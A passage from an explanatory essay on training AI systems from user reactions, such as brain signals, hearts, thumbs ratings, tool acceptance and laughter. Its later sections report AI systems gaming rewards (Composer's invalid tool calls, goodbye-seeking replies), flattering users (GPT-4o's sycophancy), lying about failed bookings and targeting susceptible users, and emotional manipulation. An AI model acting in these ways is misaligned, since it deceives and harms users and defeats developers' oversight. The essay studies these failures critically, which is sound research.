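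Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used a slower signal from changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. Their 21 participants had either watched a robot fetch a block or steered the robot themselves. For those who watched, a program had made the robot choose a poor action about half the time. The researchers trained a decoder to tell good actions from poor ones using this signal, and used its output to train a simulated robot.

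Adding the decoder's output to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to adjust the robot's estimates of how good each action was sped up learning, but only if the researchers introduced it early in training. The benefit shrank when they corrupted the output with random noise, which suggests that the brain signal was responsible for it. But the decoder's correct answer was again defined by the quality of the action, which Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what the participant thought of it. They used a public dataset and don't describe how the participants consented.

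### Gaze, mouse movements and stated preferences

Chang and colleagues used people's own stated preferences as the correct answer, which makes their study more relevant to approval. Paid online workers chose a topic they wanted to know more about, asked one or two language models at least three questions, and then scored each answer or said which of two they preferred. The dataset has 1,336 interactions with 59 people, including 695 side-by-side comparisons.

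The researchers summarized each person's gaze and mouse movements with measures such as how long they spent on an answer and how far into it they read. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. Using these measures raised prediction accuracy from about 55% to 64%. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measures using all their data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With every measure included, accuracy was 61%.

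Mouse movements were more useful than gaze. Accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse data and to 63% without the gaze data. The mouse data was especially useful for long answers, so some of the improvement probably came from deliberate scrolling, which people did to read the answer, not to express an opinion.

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had another language model grade their answers out of 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average grade by 0.12 points, and adding mouse data increased the gain to 0.35. Training directly on what people said they preferred raised the average grade by only 0.11.

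The experiment doesn't show that mouse movements reveal preferences better than people can state them, because the model that interpreted the movements had learned from those statements. The researchers also gave more weight to confident predictions during training, which they couldn't do with the statements because people hadn't said how sure they were. And the original users might not have preferred the answers that a language model graded higher.

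The participants consented to the tracking, an ethics board approved the study, and the researchers didn't record video. They worry that their results could encourage companies to track people without asking. Mouse movements are a particular concern because a website can record them without a camera.

### Is a perceived error a disapproval?

An error-related potential can reflect a person's own wrong guess, though it might seem like a spontaneous "no" because people usually dislike errors. In the guessing game, someone who guessed left and saw the robot look up had no reason to think the robot should have looked left.

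In an earlier study, Cheng and Ehrlich tried to detect when people perceived behavior as "inappropriate/unexpected/erroneous", but behavior can be one of these without being the others. If an assistant has already told twenty cruel jokes, the next one is neither unexpected nor a malfunction, but the user may still think it inappropriate. If the assistant says something kind instead, the user may be surprised and pleased. A mistake can also be welcome. *The Social Situation Affects How We Process Feedback About Our Actions* gives the example of table tennis, where one player's error benefits the other.

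The case for reading the signal as disapproval is stronger with the robot that learned gestures, because it erred when it didn't do what the person had asked. But someone who made the wrong gesture by accident might be glad that the robot did something else.

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, trained a simulated car on a brain response that is typical of surprising events rather than errors. They analyzed brain recordings from 20 people, who had all given written consent, driving in virtual reality behind a car that sometimes braked without warning. The response appeared about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the car ahead braked. It was stronger when the drivers had to brake themselves than when an automated system braked for them, which suggests that it partly reflects effort.

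A model learned to predict with 82% accuracy, from images of the road, whether a scene would produce a strong response. The researchers then penalized the simulated car by up to 1 point for each step in such a scene, in addition to 100 points for a collision. In tests with sudden braking, the car's average driving score rose from 16 to 79 out of 100. A car trained on three people's deliberate comparisons of video clips scored 66, though the scores varied widely between training runs.

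The penalty seems to have made the car safer, and the driving score is a reasonable way to check that. But the drivers were reacting to another vehicle while they themselves drove, so their brain responses can't have been judgments of the car that later learned from them. People can also be surprised by something they approve of. A passenger would probably be startled if the car braked hard to avoid a child, but would certainly want it to brake.

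The lack of an error response is even harder to interpret. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one study in which mental arithmetic weakened people's error-related potentials, and another in which boredom did. Yet both of Kim and her colleagues' formulas give the highest reward when the decoder finds no sign of an error. If the observer gets bored and stops noticing the robot's mistakes, the robot receives a higher reward for them than it would with an attentive observer.

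### When there is no correct answer to check against

All these researchers took the correct answer from a rating, a score, a finished task or a stated preference, not from the reaction. They seldom comment on this, but it means they treated reactions as evidence of the correct answer. If a viewer had grinned when the taxi hit a parked car, Cui and colleagues would not have concluded that hitting the car was right. When someone's mouse lingered on one answer but the person chose the other, Chang and colleagues treated the choice as correct and the model's prediction as wrong.

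If developers had a correct answer for every case, though, they could train on the answers and ignore the reactions. Reactions are more useful when the answers are incomplete. For example, the builders of a robot arm may be able to tell whether it delivered the can without knowing which of its movements helped. Chang and colleagues cite research finding that only 1% to 3% of users rate an assistant's replies. A developer could use those ratings to learn what mouse movements mean, then estimate what the other users think. The estimates would be less reliable if users who rate replies read them differently from users who don't.

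Learning from reactions is harder to justify when people give no reports of their own. Jaques and colleagues imagine a home assistant that learns from a user's angry or frustrated tone, so that the user never has to train it. Suppose the assistant reminds the user about a dental appointment and the user groans. If each groan counts as a penalty, the assistant will learn to stop giving reminders. The user may be annoyed about the dentist and grateful for the reminder, but the training data would not show this. Hume AI's plan to reward a language model for people's reactions on video would have the same problem wherever it lacked their own reports.

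Better sensors wouldn't remove the problem. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes recording activity in brain regions involved in valuation while a person evaluates a model's output. It suggests using the signals as "direct expressions of preference" alongside the usual reward, or training a reward model to predict both brain signals and explicit ratings. With both, developers could investigate cases where the brain signal and the rating disagree. If they instead assume that the brain signal is the preference, they can't discover when the signal is wrong. The dieter outside the bakery might respond strongly to a cake recipe and still want the assistant to stop suggesting cakes.

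Developers also need a separate measure of success to decide how much weight a reaction should get. Kim and her colleagues could tell that a weight of 0.5 was too high because the arm finished its task less often. Developers who reward an assistant for laughter can't work out from the number of laughs how many jokes users find acceptable, so they need some users to tell them.

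## Assistants trained on how users respond

Companies that run chat assistants already get feedback from some users, who tap a heart or thumb under a reply, accept or undo code, ask for another version, or complain in their next message. Nearly all of these responses are voluntary, so people have far more control over them than over a laugh or an error-related potential. But few of them take much thought, and people often respond for reasons other than judging how the assistant behaved.

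### Hearts on Meta's assistant

A heart on a reply from Meta's assistant counts as deliberate approval, though it doesn't show what the user approved of. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal partly because people who left them were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later. A thumbs-up predicted continued use less strongly. People who are fond of the assistant may both leave hearts and come back, so getting more hearts from someone wouldn't necessarily make them return.

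Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict from the conversation whether a reply would get one. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user never left hearts on anything. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, but the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

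Han and colleagues then trained the assistant on three rewards at once: one for helpfulness (as judged by annotators), one for safety, and one for predicted hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, tried three weights on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
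|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. To get those 280 extra hearts, the researchers changed how the assistant replied to everyone. Its tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The helpfulness score fell by 16%.

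The goodbyes arose because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

Han and colleagues saw visible reward hacking only in that version. But the version with a weight of 0.1 also said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one of the paper's examples, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while a reply that the reward model scored higher offers a list of resources instead. Someone who wanted to talk might have preferred the question, but counting hearts can't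 measure how the conversation would have continued.

The researchers analyzed the conversations without users' identities, under the platform's terms of service, and an internal review board judged the risk minimal. Accepting those terms and leaving a heart to say goodnight doesn't mean a user agreed that the assistant should say goodnight to more people.

### Code that programmers accept or keep

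Cursor makes a code editor, and it trains its models on what programmers do with their output. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Pressing it is voluntary but quick, and the programmer does it to get the code, not to rate the model. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

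0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does better by making no suggestion when p is below 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, getting about the same amount of useful code with 21 fewer interruptions. Ranking a video feed by watch time creates no comparable incentive to leave people alone.

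Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method; Daily Dose of DS, an online course, dates the description to March 2026. Cursor releases a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for obvious faults before releasing it again. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the responses then come from people using the current model or one very close to it. In a comparison with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Latency also fell by 10.3%, which may have prevented some complaints.

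A kept edit is usually better evidence than a heart, because the programmer can run the code before deciding whether to keep it. But the programmer may also keep an edit with a security flaw if nobody notices the flaw. A complaint is a deliberate judgment and often includes what went wrong, though software has to recognize it as a complaint.

Even with these signals, Composer found ways to raise its reward without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a set format. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so a task that ended in one could not lower the reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting those cases as failures.

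Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer enough incentive to stop asking and start editing. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward. Not penalizing inaction had worked well for the Tab model because a programmer can keep typing without a suggestion, but someone who has asked for finished code still needs it.

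Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

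That is true, but a developer still needs to find out whether the reward captures what users want. Both of Composer's tricks worked on rewards that came from real users. Cursor caught the second because its staff had chosen to monitor how often the model edited code. Users do help to expose failures they can see, such as a program that crashes, and may do so more reliably than simulated tasks. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and reports that training at this scale can also cause unexpected reward hacking.

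### Thumbs and flattery in ChatGPT

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version because the updated one was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

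The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to replies. Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, like giving a heart, is a quick, voluntary act. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable replies. The company published no figures that separate these causes.

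OpenAI still considers thumbs useful, and points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may give one to a reply that is right or one that agrees with them. It also applies to only one reply. Someone might enjoy being told that their business plan is brilliant and still not want an assistant that calls every plan brilliant, since its praise would be worthless. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

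Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. It wrote that users' feedback is critical but that interpreting it correctly is "ultimately our responsibility."

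Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority fits this change of view. OpenAI had let users' quick approval decide whether to release the model, and afterward described that approval as evidence to interpret. It said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's personality block a release even when trial users seemed pleased.

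Users in this episode gave feedback voluntarily, by pressing a button, and the model still became worse in a way that many of them disliked. The developers of the joking assistant would therefore need to do more than replace laughs with thumbs ratings, because the new assistant might flatter users about their wit.

### Companion characters

Meta also lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. The developers aimed to increase engagement, which they measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. They trained models to predict how users would respond, including heart and thumb reactions and whether a person would send another message within ten minutes. Sending a message is voluntary,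 but people may do it to complain or because they find it hard to stop.

The researchers concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, and to leave hearts on goodbyes. They often skipped a clarifying question and rewarded the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained on thumbs would favor long answers over questions. The balance of positive and negative responses also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model could score a reply by its topic instead of its quality. It could also credit a reply for satisfaction that an earlier reply had produced.

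Nie and colleagues used the predictions only to help choose training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies. This didn't prevent every failure. In tests on users' conversations, a reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. On conversations from inside the company, version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons. With real users, regular use barely changed, and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The researchers think training had pushed the model toward replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

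Seven of the eight versions Meta tested after the public launch increased engagement, raising regular use by up to 8.8% and amount of use by up to 19.4%. The annotators judged replies deliberately, but Meta had asked them which reply was more engaging. Their answers therefore helped the company predict engagement but couldn't show whether people were glad they had spent the extra time.

In test conversations, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. People who write instructions for a character presumably want it to follow them, so this drop is better evidence that the model improved by its users' standards.

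MiniMax, the company behind the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, relies more directly on behavior. It trains its role-play model, M2-her, on signals such as how long people stay and when they regenerate a reply. The company calls session length a "high-fidelity predictor of satisfaction" and the number of messages a weaker one, but it doesn't explain in its account how it measured satisfaction. It discards signals that fail a basic quality check and stops training early if the model's replies become less varied.

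MiniMax's own observations suggest caution in interpreting how users respond. It found that people press the button for another reply most at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, because they want the perfect version of the moment. The press is deliberate, but it doesn't mean that the first reply was bad. The company also reports that long-term users form deep emotional habits with particular characters, and that a technically better model can seem to them to violate the character's voice. Someone with such a habit might stay for hours because they love the story, or because they would feel guilty about leaving.

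### Tone of voice

Voice assistants can detect impatience or distress in how a person speaks. People can control their tone to some extent, but they seldom choose it to evaluate the assistant. Hume AI proposed using such reactions as a reward. Other researchers have instead treated tone as part of the message the assistant should respond to.

*ParaS2S* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a spoken reply fit the user's message in both content and style, according to *TASTE2* (2026), which reviews work on adapting to a speaker's voice. The reward measures that fit, not whether the user sounds happier afterward. The scoring guide in *ParaS2S* gives five points to a reply that offers a sad user appropriate comfort or recognizes that a compliment was sarcastic, and four to a reply with suitable words in a flat tone.

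This arrangement avoids some of the trouble with groans. If a user groans at a reminder about the dentist, an assistant trained this way could sympathize and still give the next reminder, because the groan doesn't count as a penalty. But the scoring guide contains judgments that users didn't make. It gives top marks for using trendy slang with a young person, who might find this patronizing, and for fitting suggestions to the user's apparent gender. A developer would have to ask users whether they want these things.

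### What people type next

A follow-up message takes more effort than a heart and can contain much more information. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The assistant answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user repeats that they had asked for one word. The proposed method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer with and without the complaint in view:

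signal = log P(word | conversation and complaint) − log P(word | conversation)

If the complaint lowers the probability of a word from 60% to 6% (invented numbers), the signal is about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in similar conversations. This penalizes the unnecessary words without necessarily penalizing the correct "yes", whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer.

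In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), when a user's follow-up asks for a change, a model rewrites the earlier reply accordingly, and training favors the rewrite over the original. The method also summarizes each person's past conversations as a profile of their preferences, so one user's request for more statistics needn't change the answers everyone else gets.

Many follow-ups contain no judgment. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on real conversations, classes "Okay, next question" as neutral and counts a message as positive engagement only if it shows clear enthusiasm. This is stricter than Meta's early measure, which treated any message within ten minutes as a good sign. However, when a message is unclear, *WildReward*'s guidelines let the grader mark the assistant's reply up or down based on its quality. The resulting label may be accurate, but it reflects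 the grader's opinion rather than the user's.

### What the user is able to judge

A grader who reads every message correctly can still learn the wrong lesson if the user was mistaken. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small language models that trained each night on the day's attempts. In an online shopping task, the simulated users knew whether the model had bought the right item. In a customer-service task, they could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the model had done what they asked.

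A separate judge model read each user's reaction and decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. One version of this judge misread polite disappointment as approval, and three of the five shopping models trained with it collapsed after a single night's training. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With it, four of five shopping models performed nearly as well for two weeks as models trained on the true outcomes, though they declined later, when usable training examples were scarce. In customer service, the judge interpreted the reactions correctly. But a reaction carries no information that the user did not have, as Kongsilp notes, and 80% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

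Whether users can check the result helps to explain why the products fared differently, although real people may be more or less polite than simulated ones. A programmer who runs the code can check it, like the shopper who knows what arrived, but a person who gives a thumbs-up to confident medical advice often can't, like the customer who can't see the database. The results at Meta also fit this explanation, since the reward model learned a good deal about tone, which users can judge at once, and little about factual accuracy, which they often can't.

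People may discover a mistake later without the assistant's developers hearing of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.018% of them, or about 1 in 5,500, users showed signs of having acted in ways that didn't fit their own values, such as saying they couldn't believe they had listened. The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, since people who regret following advice may not return to the conversation to say so. If they gave the advice a thumbs-up at the time, that rating would stay in the training data.

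The companies noticed their problems when they looked at evidence other than the user response they were rewarding. Han and colleagues used a helpfulness score and read the replies. If Meta had counted only hearts, its most heavily trained version would have looked like the best of the three. Cursor tracked how often Composer edited code. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something wrong before the release, but the company gave more weight to users' approval.

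Even well-informed users may respond in ways they would not endorse on reflection. The shopper in Kongsilp's experiment and a programmer who wants a program to run both have fixed goals, so thinking longer would seldom change their minds. People responding to a companion character or a joke may still be working out what they want, and they may change their minds an hour later without having learned anything new.

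## When a system can cause the reaction it learns from

An assistant can influence people who are still working out what they want from it. If it chooses which jokes to tell someone and learns from the laughter, training shifts its choices toward whatever brings more laughs. A laugh that was reasonable evidence of approval before training may therefore be poor evidence afterward.

### How training weakens the evidence

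In the invented example, the user would on reflection approve of 40 of the assistant's 100 jokes. They laughed at 60% of those and at 30% of the rest, so a laugh raised the probability of approval from 40% to 57%. Suppose the developers now reward laughter, and the assistant learns to chuckle after each punchline. Laughter is contagious, so the chuckle might work mainly on jokes at which the user would otherwise hold back. If the user comes to laugh at 60% of the unwanted jokes too, then

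P(approval | laugh) = (0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.60 = 40%

A laugh now doesn't change the probability that the user approves of a joke. The training still looks like a success because the user laughs at 60 of every 100 jokes instead of 42. Developers who still relied on the old rates would assume that the user approved of about 34 of those 60 jokes, but the user actually approved of 24.

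Training could also make laughter more informative. If the assistant learned the user's taste and raised laughter at wanted jokes from 60% to 90%, while laughter at unwanted jokes stayed at 30%, a laugh would raise the probability of approval to 67%. But there would be only 54 laughs per 100 jokes, so a reward that counts laughs would favor the chuckle. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target.

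Training on real users' reactions protects against one kind of error, since a reward model may give a high score to something that nobody would respond to. It doesn't protect against an assistant that gets genuine laughs at jokes people would rather not hear. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, holds that signals from real users "directly reflect real user preferences" and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. In live tests, training on these signals raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model's predictions. But a rise in watch time can't show whether people were watching videos they would rather not have been shown.

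### Targeting the users who respond

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chat models on approval from users simulated by other language models. The approval represented a deliberate thumbs-up, but the experiments show what can happen when a system can influence the source of its reward. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the model toward the replies users liked most and away from those they liked least, and repeated the process with the new version.

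In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. In another, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but its booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The main model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in both settings. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

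The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first setting susceptible. Background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users while giving everyone else sensible advice, even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible. A developer who read 50 random conversations would expect to find only one with a susceptible user. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were also no worse than before training. An assistant rewarded for laughter might learn which users laugh when they are nervous and tell its harshest jokes only to them.

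Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from lying about bookings to more subtly discouraging people from traveling, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

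Later work found that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings for 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and made half the users susceptible. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting, but more when the assistant was a general chatbot giving advice or discussing politics. The therapy prompt described the model as a therapist and the user as vulnerable, and larger models seem to have responded with caution. In the other settings, the model had to infer susceptibility from how the user wrote, and larger models were better at this.

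Safety training helped in the therapy setting. Two models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models the same size as those two showed little or no exploitation. The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training could reinforce only what a model already tended to say. The earlier experiments picked the ten best and ten worst conversations from 160, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to enter the training data.

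Since both studies used simulated users, they can't show how many real people would reward an assistant for encouraging a relapse. ChatGPT's sycophantic update suggests that real users reward at least some flattery.

### Whose preferences count

A system can change what people like without deceiving anyone. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people come to like things simply by encountering them. In one experiment, people saw pictures of invented products, and each additional viewing raised their rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers model this by moving a person's preference a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever the system shows. If the fraction is 10% (an invented figure), seven showings close more than half the gap between the original preference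 and what is shown. A recommender that kept showing someone sports could create the interest it later measured. Repetition can also make people like something less, because they tire of it. In another study, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers whose approval a system should seek if a person's preferences change. It lets the reward function depend on the person's state of mind. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first scores each showing at −100, but a single showing turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. The total for five showings therefore depends on whether they are scored by Bob's original preferences or his later ones.

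| Preferences used | Total for five showings |
|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −500 |
| Those he would have had without the system | −500 |
| Those he has at each moment | −100 + (4 × 100) = +300 |
| Those he ends up with | +500 |

A system that adds up smiles as they occur judges each one by the person's preferences at that moment, as do recommenders trained to maximize engagement over time. By this standard, the system should convert Bob if it expects at least three showings. Kahneman's sum of momentary feelings has the same weakness if a system can change what people enjoy. Carroll and colleagues liken the last row, where the system has even more reason to influence Bob, to collecting ratings after a reply.

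The developers could use Bob's original preferences, which works if he starts out as a skeptic. But if he already believed the theories when the developers recorded his preferences, the system would keep showing him those theories and would draw him back if he began to have doubts. The developers could instead use the preferences he would have had without the system. This allows his preferences to change over time, but it gives the system no credit for helping him develop better than he would have alone. It also requires the developers to know how he would have developed without the system.

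Making the system plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. A system that judged each showing separately, by Bob's preferences at that moment, would leave him alone because the first showing counts as a loss of 100. But it might also choose misleading headlines, since it would count the click and ignore the later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. Each either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that it often left the system unable to act. One of their own proposals lets a system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction, which rules out every action in Bob's case.

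Choosing which of Bob's preferences should count is a normative decision about which changes in a person are legitimate, so more data about him wouldn't settle it. If the example kept the same numbers but replaced the conspiracy theories with opera, which Bob finds tedious until he has heard some, many people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues also observe that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Under reflective endorsement, one would ask Bob what he thinks of the change itself, but their model has no explicit way to represent preferences about changes in preference. And if the system caused the change, it may also have caused his later endorsement.

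A user whom the assistant has gradually taught to enjoy cruel jokes is in Bob's position. If developers treat that user's laughter as approval of the jokes, they favor the user's current tastes over the user's earlier objections, perhaps without noticing that they had a choice.

### People who know that a system is learning from them

People can also change how they react in order to influence what a system does. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with a music player they had built. They analyzed the behavior of 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told about half of them that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music at the end, and told the rest that it was learning what people in general like. In both groups, the player chose songs at random, so the music couldn't explain a difference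 in behavior.

Listeners who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the player faster. A platform that treated short listening times as a sign of disinterest would have misunderstood these listeners.

People's beliefs about the player's method also affected how they used it. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the player would rely more on likes and dislikes, and others that it would rely more on listening time. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, and the second 6.4. Some may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But people who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, and nobody had told them that those clicks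 counted.

In a survey afterward, nearly half described using similar tactics on real platforms, although ChatGPT classified their answers and the estimate varied considerably between runs. One person hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Some avoided clicking "like" on songs they enjoyed, to keep similar ones from filling their feed. Another person moved quickly past uninteresting posts because "I do not want to linger too long."

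For that last person, dwell time has become partly voluntary, which gives the user some control over the feed and makes it more reasonable to interpret the signal as a choice. It also comes closer to consent, since the user knows what lingering does. But a user can send a signal to steer a system without necessarily judging the item on the screen. The thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song was a request for different songs, and a system that treated it as praise would have learned something false.

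People who want to influence what a system learns from them have to monitor themselves. Someone who skips a favorite song to protect their recommendations misses out on hearing it. Laughter would probably be harder to manage than the clicks and listening time that Cen and colleagues studied. A user who knew that the assistant was learning from their laughs would have to suppress them at every joke they didn't want repeated, which is hardest when the joke is very funny. Users would be on guard in conversations where they might otherwise relax, and those with less control over their faces and voices would have less say in how the assistant behaved.

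Developers could keep people's reactions spontaneous by not telling them what the reactions are for, as Cui and colleagues did with the viewers of their simulated taxi. But then people can't agree to that use or correct what the system learns. If developers do explain the purpose, people will produce or hold back some reactions on purpose.

### Manipulating deliberate approval

Systems can also manipulate deliberate approval, so this danger alone is no reason to trust a rating over a laugh. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a language model that stood in for customers. One assistant received its ratings right after each conversation and learned to make false claims, such as telling a customer who needed 8K resolution that a television had it. The other received its ratings after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, including whether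 the product met the customer's requirement.

The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people. Right after choosing whether to buy, people gave the two almost the same score out of 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Assistant trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
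| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

With the first assistant, people's immediate ratings didn't correlate significantly with how well their decisions served them. The assistant had made ratings weaker evidence of approval, much as the chuckle had done to laughs. The remedy worked because the simulated outcome didn't depend on what the assistant had told the customer, so the assistant gained nothing by raising false hopes. The remedy suits purchases with a clear requirement better than jokes, because no later fact can show whether the user should have approved of a joke.

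The evidence about paid annotators is less clear. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, reported that standard training made models better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. A later critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that in one task the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. When the critics gave the models the full stories, switched to a newer model and made other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the experiments, without the tests on people. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the paper shows how strongly this affects ordinary training with annotators. A model also usually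 has less information about its annotators than about its users, which makes individual annotators harder to target.

### Whether reactions are worse

A system can often get a reaction without giving the person any reason to approve. The shopping assistant had to create a false belief to win an undeserved thumbs-up, and people lowered their ratings when they learned the truth. The laugh that follows a chuckle doesn't depend on a belief, so there may be no false belief to correct. The user might laugh again even after learning about the trick.

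A system can also get deliberate approval by manipulating people's feelings, so this difference is one of degree. In *CogManip* (2026), researchers instructed models to pursue goals such as steering the user toward an option or making them more dependent. The models tended to use emotional tactics that weakened users' autonomy and resistance. Someone who gives a high rating out of guilt has made a choice, but that choice may reflect little of their judgment.

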